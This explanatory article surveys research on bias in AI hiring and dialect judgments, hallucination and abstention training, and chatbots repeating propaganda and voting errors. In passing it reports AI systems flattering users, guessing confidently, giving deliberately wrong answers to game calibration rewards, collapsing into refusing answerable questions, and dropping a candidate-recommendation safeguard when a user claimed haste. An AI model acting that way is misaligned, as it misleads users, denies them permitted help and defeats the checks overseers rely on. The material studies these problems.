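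| Model | Score before editing | Score after editing | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 3.7 |

Setting the signal to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while moving activations to the midpoint did much less damage. In settings without bias, the midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, so it didn't achieve equality by accepting or rejecting everyone.

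The study covered only Black and white applicants and only men and women. An employer concerned about age or disability would need to find and test other directions. It would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. The edit makes the model treat similar résumés alike, but it doesn't correct for unequal opportunities that affected what applicants could put on them.

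### Prejudice against a dialect

People also reveal their background through the way they write. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared models' judgments of texts in African American English and standard American English. Although the prompts didn't mention race, the models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Larger models and training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

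Newer models still show this prejudice. All 19 models that Törnberg tested rated messages in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated and less employable. The difference in employability was statistically significant in 14 of the models. Llama 4 Maverick was an extreme case, with significant differences on 15 of 16 questions.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same thing in African American English and another dialect. The models generally gave the African American English tweets worse ratings, and the differences grew when they rated both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference was about 52% larger, but some other versions of Llama didn't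 show a consistent increase. The finding matters for hiring because employers often want to compare candidates directly.

A test based on names could easily miss bias against a dialect. GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' audit but rated African American English less favourably in Kondapally and colleagues' test. Training that changes how a model responds to names may therefore not change how it responds to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found more prejudice when race was implicit than when the prompt stated it. But Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the ratings more unequal, particularly in side-by-side comparisons, so a model that shows less prejudice when race is stated will not necessarily do so when a dialect is named.

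Test results also depend on the type of question. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports little difference between dialects when three models chose between two jobs for a speaker. But in open-ended answers, the models inferred less education and a lower social class from African American English. The test used only 15 pairs of sentences, so it could have missed a modest difference in the job choices.

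Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English one. This reduced the differences for half of the traits but increased them for some others, and the improvements didn't carry over consistently to side-by-side comparisons. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better, but their effect varied with the wording and between runs.

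Activation editing has also shown promise for reducing dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which continuations of real tweets six models preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers found the direction in each model's activations that separates African American English from standard English, then added some of it at the four layers that most affected the preference. This moved the models towards matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives tested, which included instructions and fine-tuning, and largely preserved their fluency in standard English. But the test measured which wording the models preferred, so it doesn't show whether the edit would make them rate speakers of the two dialects as equally employable.

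## Can a language model be trained not to state falsehoods?

A language model can treat all users equally and still give them false information. Developers can reduce false statements by training a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. In one experiment, this training cut wrong answers by more than half, but the models also gave slightly fewer right answers. It does much less to reduce false statements that a model makes confidently.

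### Why models make things up

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Their explanation has three premises:

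1. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate the text it learns from, and this leads to false statements even if all of that text is true.
2. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.
3. Developers choose and adjust their models to score well on those benchmarks.

If all three are true, models will keep guessing when they are unsure.

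The claim about pretraining rests on a proof. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can act as a judge, because one can count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × judging error − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

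The judging error is the share of statements a model misjudges in a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. δ measures one kind of miscalibration and is normally small after pretraining. If a model misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least about 20% of what it generates, minus the two corrections, will be false.

A model cannot judge some facts without having read them. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. In a simplified setting, the proof gives a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The first correction to this estimate is small because each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others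 are missing from the data. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times.

Kalai and colleagues checked the premise about grading against ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

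### Objections to the argument

The proof applies to well-calibrated pretrained models, so it doesn't support some writers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text poorly.

Other errors are not caused by missing facts. In each of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Making a model more capable is a better remedy for such errors than making it more cautious.

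The premise about developers is the hardest to establish. The survey shows how benchmarks award points but doesn't measure how much those points influence any particular model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Still, training experiments show that rewarding accuracy alone can have the predicted effect.

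### How large should the penalty be?

The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

q − L × (1 − q)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. A model that is 60% sure should answer when L = 1, for an expected gain of 0.2 points, and decline when L = 3, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

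In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 40.

| | Answers everything | Declines the 40 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 54 |
| Wrong | 38 | 6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with L = 0 | **62** | 54 |
| Score with L = 1 | 24 | **48** |
| Score with L = 3 | −52 | **36** |

Ordinary accuracy is the row with L = 0, the only one in which guessing wins.

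Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should appear in each question, because the right amount of caution depends on the use. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. When the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but stating it evidently wasn't sufficient. With penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know".

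### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built the penalty for wrong answers into training, with L = 1. The method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only right answers earn a reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same score, so training cannot favour the honest answer. *TruthRL* gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so admitting ignorance scores one point more than being wrong.

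Researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in several ways and tested them on four sets of factual questions. The table gives average percentages for the tests in which the models had no documents to consult.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: "I don't know" | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32 | 53 | 15 | 23 | 61 | 16 |
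| Imitating correct answers | 25 | 75 | 0 | 21 | 79 | 0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 37 | 63 | 0 | 29 | 71 | 1 |
| TruthRL | 31 | 21 | 49 | 19 | 13 | 69 |

Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy, but it also made both models answer nearly every question and get more of them wrong. This is good evidence that accuracy scores encourage guessing. TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 21% and lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. When Llama answered, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38%. With retrieved documents to consult, it gave more right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

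The size of the reward for saying "I don't know" matters a great deal. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on about 8,000 questions. A right answer earned +1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" a reward r that they varied. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table shows the percentages of right, wrong and "I don't know" answers on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

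| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At the highest reward, Granite stopped answering altogether. This may have been its best strategy, because it could answer only about half the questions correctly. If it couldn't distinguish those questions from the rest, no answer was likely enough to be correct to justify giving it.

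Qwen did better, but its caution also lost it many right answers. Before training, and with "I don't know" available, it got 65% right and 27% wrong. After training at the highest reward, it gave about 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That trade-off might be acceptable in a hospital, but it would not be in a pub quiz. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

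Training can also fail when the model almost never declines to answer beforehand. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite initially answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. After training, the rate was zero. When Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it went on to decline 39% of the problems.

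### Letting the user set the standard

A fixed penalty for wrong answers makes a model equally cautious with every user. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow a target in the prompt, such as 90% accuracy on the questions it answers. The model then loses p/(1 − p) points for each wrong answer, where p is the target, so the penalty is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

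An earlier attempt failed because the model behaved the same way whatever its target, even though higher targets carried larger penalties for wrong answers. Researchers traced the failure to a routine training step that divides the scores in each group of sampled answers by their spread. If half the answers in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know", the scores are 0.5 above and below the average with a penalty of 1, and 4.5 above and below with a penalty of 9. Dividing by the spread makes them 1 above and below in both cases, so the model can't learn that an error is worse under the larger penalty. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets so that huge penalties wouldn't make training unstable.

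Researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 questions about mathematics and general knowledge. Across eight benchmarks, raising the accuracy target in the instruction from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the smaller model declined from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

The method barely improved the reliability of the models' answers to obscure factual questions. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, the smaller model's accuracy fell short of its targets by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. The method led the model to decline more questions, but nearly all the answers it still gave were wrong.

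### When the reward silences the model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that penalties for errors can make a model refuse questions it can answer. In their analysis, this happens if answering everything would lose points on average and whether the model answers depends on internal features that all questions share. Penalties on hard questions then also reduce its tendency to answer easy ones.

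Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it has little chance to recover. The training signal is proportional to a × (1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This is 0.25 when a is 50%, but about 0.01 when a is 1%. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should push the model back towards answering, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. The average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was going well.

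Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Across 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from about 100% to under 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse didn't occur in a control run without the rewards and penalties from hard questions. In a single run, a larger model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

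TruthRL avoided this, perhaps because its training questions were easier relative to its modest penalty. Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, so their result is a warning about certain training sets and doesn't rule out abstention rewards in general.

Their repair is to make the model answer every question in training and also report its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

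reward = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. If it were the whole reward, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.79 on average by honestly reporting 0.3, but 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models trained on real datasets with badly designed rewards do learn to give deliberately wrong answers, and sets out which rewards prevent this.

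After training, the operator chooses a confidence threshold and replaces every answer that falls below it with "I don't know". With this method, the larger model in Che and colleagues' tests answered 98% of the questions, and its confidence scores were accurate. The researchers read these scores from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

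As with the hiring models, it is better to train the model to produce informative scores and set the threshold afterwards. An operator can then raise the threshold for medical questions without retraining the model.

### Why approval favours confidence and flattery

Preference tuning for most chatbots relies on human approval. A second model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that this model rates highly. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this tuning makes chatbots repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

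But raters can penalize only the errors they notice. Suppose they compare 100 confident guesses, half of them right, with "I don't know". They check 40 of the guesses and prefer the 20 that are right. They judge the other 60 by impression and prefer the guess 45 times. Overall, they prefer the guess in 65 of the 100 comparisons, so the chatbot learns to guess. In the TruthRL experiments, a version of Llama trained on human feedback gave slightly more wrong answers than the original (58% against 53%) and far fewer right ones.

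Flattery arises in much the same way, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that human raters, and the models trained to predict their choices, sometimes scored a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake above a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

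OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its pre-release checks. In 2023, researchers at Google found that fine-tuning a model on examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer reduced the problem. However, Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models almost never invent references but agree with users more than earlier ones did.

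Rewarding a model for abstaining doesn't directly address flattery, because a model that agrees with a user's mistake may answer correctly when the user expresses no opinion. A better test for flattery is to ask the same question with and without the user's view and check whether the answer changes, much like a paired audit.

### Checking the answer afterwards

An operator can also look for signs of invention in a model's answers without retraining the model, for example by asking the same question several times. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer may give incompatible answers on different attempts. DeepSeek-V3 did this when asked for Kalai's birthday.

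Kalai and colleagues tested a simple consistency check on the four leading models. Each model answered each question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know". This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the penalty for an error, the check improved the score at every penalty level.

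The check catches only errors that vary between answers. If a model guesses a birthday at random, two guesses will match about once in 365 attempts. If it has learned a wrong date and gives it 90% of the time, two answers will match at least 81% of the time, so the check will usually miss the error. Training also affects how well the check works. Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among more samples steadily reduced the original Llama's errors, but gave only limited help after the model was trained for accuracy alone.

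A second model can check a long answer one claim at a time. If a biography contains 20 claims and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 67%. A checker that removed 90% of the false claims would raise this to about 96%. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of true claims, it would remove about two true statements from each biography. That may still be better than declining to write the biography. But unless the second model has different knowledge or a reliable source, it will miss the errors it shares with the first.

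### How often do current models make things up?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes results on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model with a lower rate can therefore give more wrong answers. One that gets 80 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 50% gives 10 wrong answers, while one that gets 30 right and has a rate of 20% gives 14. A low rate also doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. On an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a model with only about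 a billion parameters.

The rates vary widely even among capable models. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, lists 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The rates therefore seem to depend heavily on how developers train a model, as well as on how much it knows.

Models have improved quickly on the benchmark's combined score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 out of 100.

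Models also make occasional mistakes on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get such questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Consistency is a demanding standard, because a model that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row.

### Errors the model is sure of

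None of these rewards makes a model decline an answer that it wrongly rates as almost certain. Suppose many pages in the training data claim that a particular drug cures strokes, and the model comes to treat this as 95% likely. It should answer if it is more than 75% sure with L = 3, or more than 90% sure with L = 9, so it will repeat the claim under either penalty. Asking it twice won't help, because it will probably give the same answer both times.

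Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy errors from their training text, although their proof assumes that all the text is true. Training can correct a copied error if someone supplies the right answer, because the model then loses points for a confident mistake. But the developer has to know which claims are false and include questions about them. Correcting the other errors requires better information, either in the training data or in documents the model consults when it answers, and documents from the web can also be false.

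## When a chatbot searches the web, how can it avoid repeating false sources?

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, a process called retrieval. Retrieval gives a model facts it could not have learned in training, such as this year's voting deadlines, but it also exposes it to whatever other people have published. In a 2026 test, chatbots with web access corrected false claims from foreign governments about three-quarters of the time. In other tests, chatbots did worse on subjects that reliable publishers rarely cover.

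### A recommender inside the chatbot

Retrieval usually takes five steps:

1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine ranks web pages for each query.
3. The system selects some of the top pages and extracts the passages that look most relevant.
4. The model receives those passages along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer and cites pages in support of it.

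In steps 2 and 3, a recommender chooses pages for a language model, so an error can start in either the recommender or the model. Suppose the web contains 40 pages claiming that a drug cures strokes and one trial report showing that it lowers the yearly risk of stroke from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the search returns ten of the 40 pages, the model will probably repeat the false claim, even if it reads them accurately. If the search returns the trial report, the model could still misstate the risk as 1 in 1,000. A better model would help with the second error but might not help with the first.

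Chatbots both repeat false sources accurately and make claims their sources don't support. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot wrongly confirmed it, accurately repeating the source it cited, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in which the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were invented.

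The user's wording may also affect the search. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 debunked claims to four assistants, posing either as a fact-checker or as a believer looking for confirmation. Low-credibility sites made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's rated sources for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, a difference that could be chance. The differences for the other assistants were even smaller.

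### Propaganda written for chatbots

In 2024 a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda published 3.6 million articles that spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. That is about 17,000 articles per claim. NewsGuard believes the network is trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

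Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 disinformation sources in the assistants' answers about the war in Ukraine, and roughly three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. But low-credibility sites made up only 1.5% to 4.6% of each assistant's rated sources on the war. NPR found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results did.

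The competing explanation is that chatbots repeat propaganda when they can find little else. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The results on Taiwan fit this explanation. Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated 35% of pro-China claims about Taiwan but 20% of those about the West, probably because few foreign outlets cover Taiwanese local news.

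The two explanations are compatible, since flooding should work best where few other pages compete with it, but they suggest different remedies. If volume is the problem, search engines can block the network or count its copies as one source, but if accurate pages are missing, somebody has to publish them.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has tested whether chatbots correct their answers after a fact check is published. From February 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about circulating claims just before publishing its fact checks, and asked them again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real corrected itself after the fact check appeared. But two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as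 real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

The fact checks may not account for all of the improvement, since other outlets may have covered the same stories in the meantime and a model's answers vary anyway. But several corrected answers cited the fact checks, so some of the errors seem to have been due to a missing source. Other errors persisted after the fact checks were published.

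OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of their ordinary products. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. This objection is serious because most of the errors concerned pictures or footage that a model might not have been able to see. Google said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them, but Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when published corrections were available.

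### Foreign falsehoods, chatbots and search engines

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard ran a more controlled test. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, three of which also produced AI summaries.

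An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the claim, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time, and AI summaries did so in a smaller majority of cases. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Microsoft Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a false claim at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries failed more often. The chatbots' advantage is probably real, because the standard for search was lenient: a results page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if few users would click it. The test is less useful for comparing chatbots with each other, because with 30 questions each, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15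 points.

Google replied that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said it tells users they are dealing with AI and encourages them to check sources. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with it.

### Voting questions

Voting rules pose a different problem, because a reliable source nearly always exists. NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) on 2 November, the day before the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the story drew on a study of seven chatbots and search tools that Dewey Square Group carried out for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In October, 13.9% of answers about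 how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

NPR tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates to invented voters. All declined at first. When NPR asked again and added that the user was "in a hurry", all except Gemini gave some of the voters lists of candidates.

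OpenAI said this experiment was designed to provoke a particular response and didn't represent ordinary use. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG ran part of its study through a developer interface. IFPG replied that it had compared the two routes and found similar results. Anthropic also said that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its American conversations in one week of September. That figure doesn't cover questions about deadlines, where IFPG found the factual errors.

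Several other groups tested chatbots' election answers in 2026. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, examined answers to general voting questions. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test in which Forum AI asked chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a *Washington Post* review of 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. False information in the guides usually traced back to other AI-generated websites.

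| Test | Subject | What counted against the chatbots | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | Foreign false claims | No clear, correct debunk | about 25% |
| Lin and Blachez | Pro-China false claims | Repeating the claim, in English | 24% |
| | | Repeating the claim, in Mandarin | 33% |
| Forum AI | Elections | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| | | At least one factual error | 36% |
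| ISD | Voting | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| | | Could mislead a voter | 12% |
| IFPG | Voting | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| | | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| *Washington Post* | Finding a voter's district | No district found | 48% |
| | | Wrong district, when one was given | 22% |

### Why the rates can't be compared

Forum AI's two figures describe the same answers, and the higher one is two and a half times the lower because it also includes bias and poor sources. The table therefore doesn't show that chatbots handle Russian propaganda better than American elections.

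Refusals also affect how chatbots score on tests of false claims. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which NewsGuard counts as a failure. A test that counted only false statements would show a smaller gap.

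A change in the questions can change a score within weeks. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 25%, down from 40% in June. NewsGuard picks claims from the news, so July's claims may have been easier.

A chatbot's ranking can reverse from one test to another. In August 2025, Perplexity repeated 47% of the false claims in NewsGuard's test, the second-worst result of ten chatbots, according to The Decoder. In a study by Vykopal and colleagues from the second half of 2025, Perplexity cited the most credible sources of the four assistants tested. NewsGuard measured what the answers affirmed, while the study measured what they cited.

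Testers choose difficult subjects on purpose, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong. If 1% of a person's questions touched on a false narrative and the chatbot failed on a quarter of those, it would fail on 1 question in 400. The rates also don't measure what people end up believing. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that people who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as people who used search engines.

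### Weighting sources by credibility

A developer can reduce errors at the ranking stage by multiplying each page's relevance by a credibility rating. A page with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2 scores 0.18, so it ranks below a page with a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 0.9, which scores 0.54.

Rating sites for reliability may not be enough when many of them repeat the same false story. Suppose a search finds 30 copies of a false story on sites rated 0.1 and two independent accurate reports on sites rated 0.9. A system that adds up the ratings on each side will prefer the false story by 3.0 to 1.8. If it recognises the copies and counts them once, the accurate reports win by 1.8 to 0.1.

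Vykopal and colleagues' results suggest that being selective helps. The credibility figures in the table leave out unrated sites.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Low-credibility sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations citing disinformation | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
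| Claims that a cited source supports | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |
| Claims that a credible source supports | 77% | 75% | 81% | 72% |

Only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but 15% of its conversations cited a disinformation site, partly because it cited so many pages. The low-credibility share was 0.4% when GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, compared with 2.2% when it did not. However, it switched automatically, in 58 of 600 conversations, and better sources may already have been available for those questions.

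Blocking bad sites doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blacklists untrustworthy ones, but the chatbot still repeated false claims in 38% of its answers across the two languages.

### Tying each claim to a passage

A system can also check whether its sources support its answer. Vykopal and colleagues split each answer into single factual claims and rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. They then found the five most relevant passages in the cited pages and used a language model to judge whether those passages supported the claim, contradicted it or left it unverifiable. A company could use the same check as an output filter, deleting unsupported claims before showing an answer.

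Unlike filters that need their own store of facts, this one needs only the cited pages, so it suits errors the chatbot introduces as it writes. It can't catch errors in the pages themselves. If a page falsely states that millions signed a petition, an answer that repeats the number passes. The check may also make false answers more persuasive by giving every sentence a citation. Among Qwen Chat's answers that cited at least one low-credibility site, such sites supported around 60% of the factual claims. A useful check must therefore test whether a *credible* passage supports each claim, which again depends on the credibility ratings.

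### Reporting disagreement

When sources conflict, a chatbot can describe the conflict instead of picking a side. ChatGPT did this well in NPR's test when it noted that the figures for the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Meta AI did it badly when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and gave its first caution in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped reading.

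Vague attribution can also keep an error in circulation. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated small communities in which language models wrote articles from a mix of accurate and false material. After two rounds, Liu split each community into two versions, one that used the models' own articles as source material for the next round and one that used outside material instead. Both versions kept receiving three false items for every accurate one.

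By the fifth round, returning the articles had raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points. Each version produced 96 articles in that round (twelve facts, four models and two writers), so seven more articles contained the claim and eight fewer endorsed it. The differences also varied between facts and models. The effect is small, but the mechanism is plausible, because a sentence such as "some reports place the briefing in Houston" repeats the false location in full for the next writer without endorsing it.

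In a second experiment, Liu removed the false details from the returned articles, but the models mostly kept reproducing the errors because the original false material was still there. Cleaning up AI-written pages may therefore do little while their sources stay online. A chatbot that mentions a false claim should name who made it and, if the evidence shows the claim is false, say so plainly.

### Declining when nothing reliable turns up

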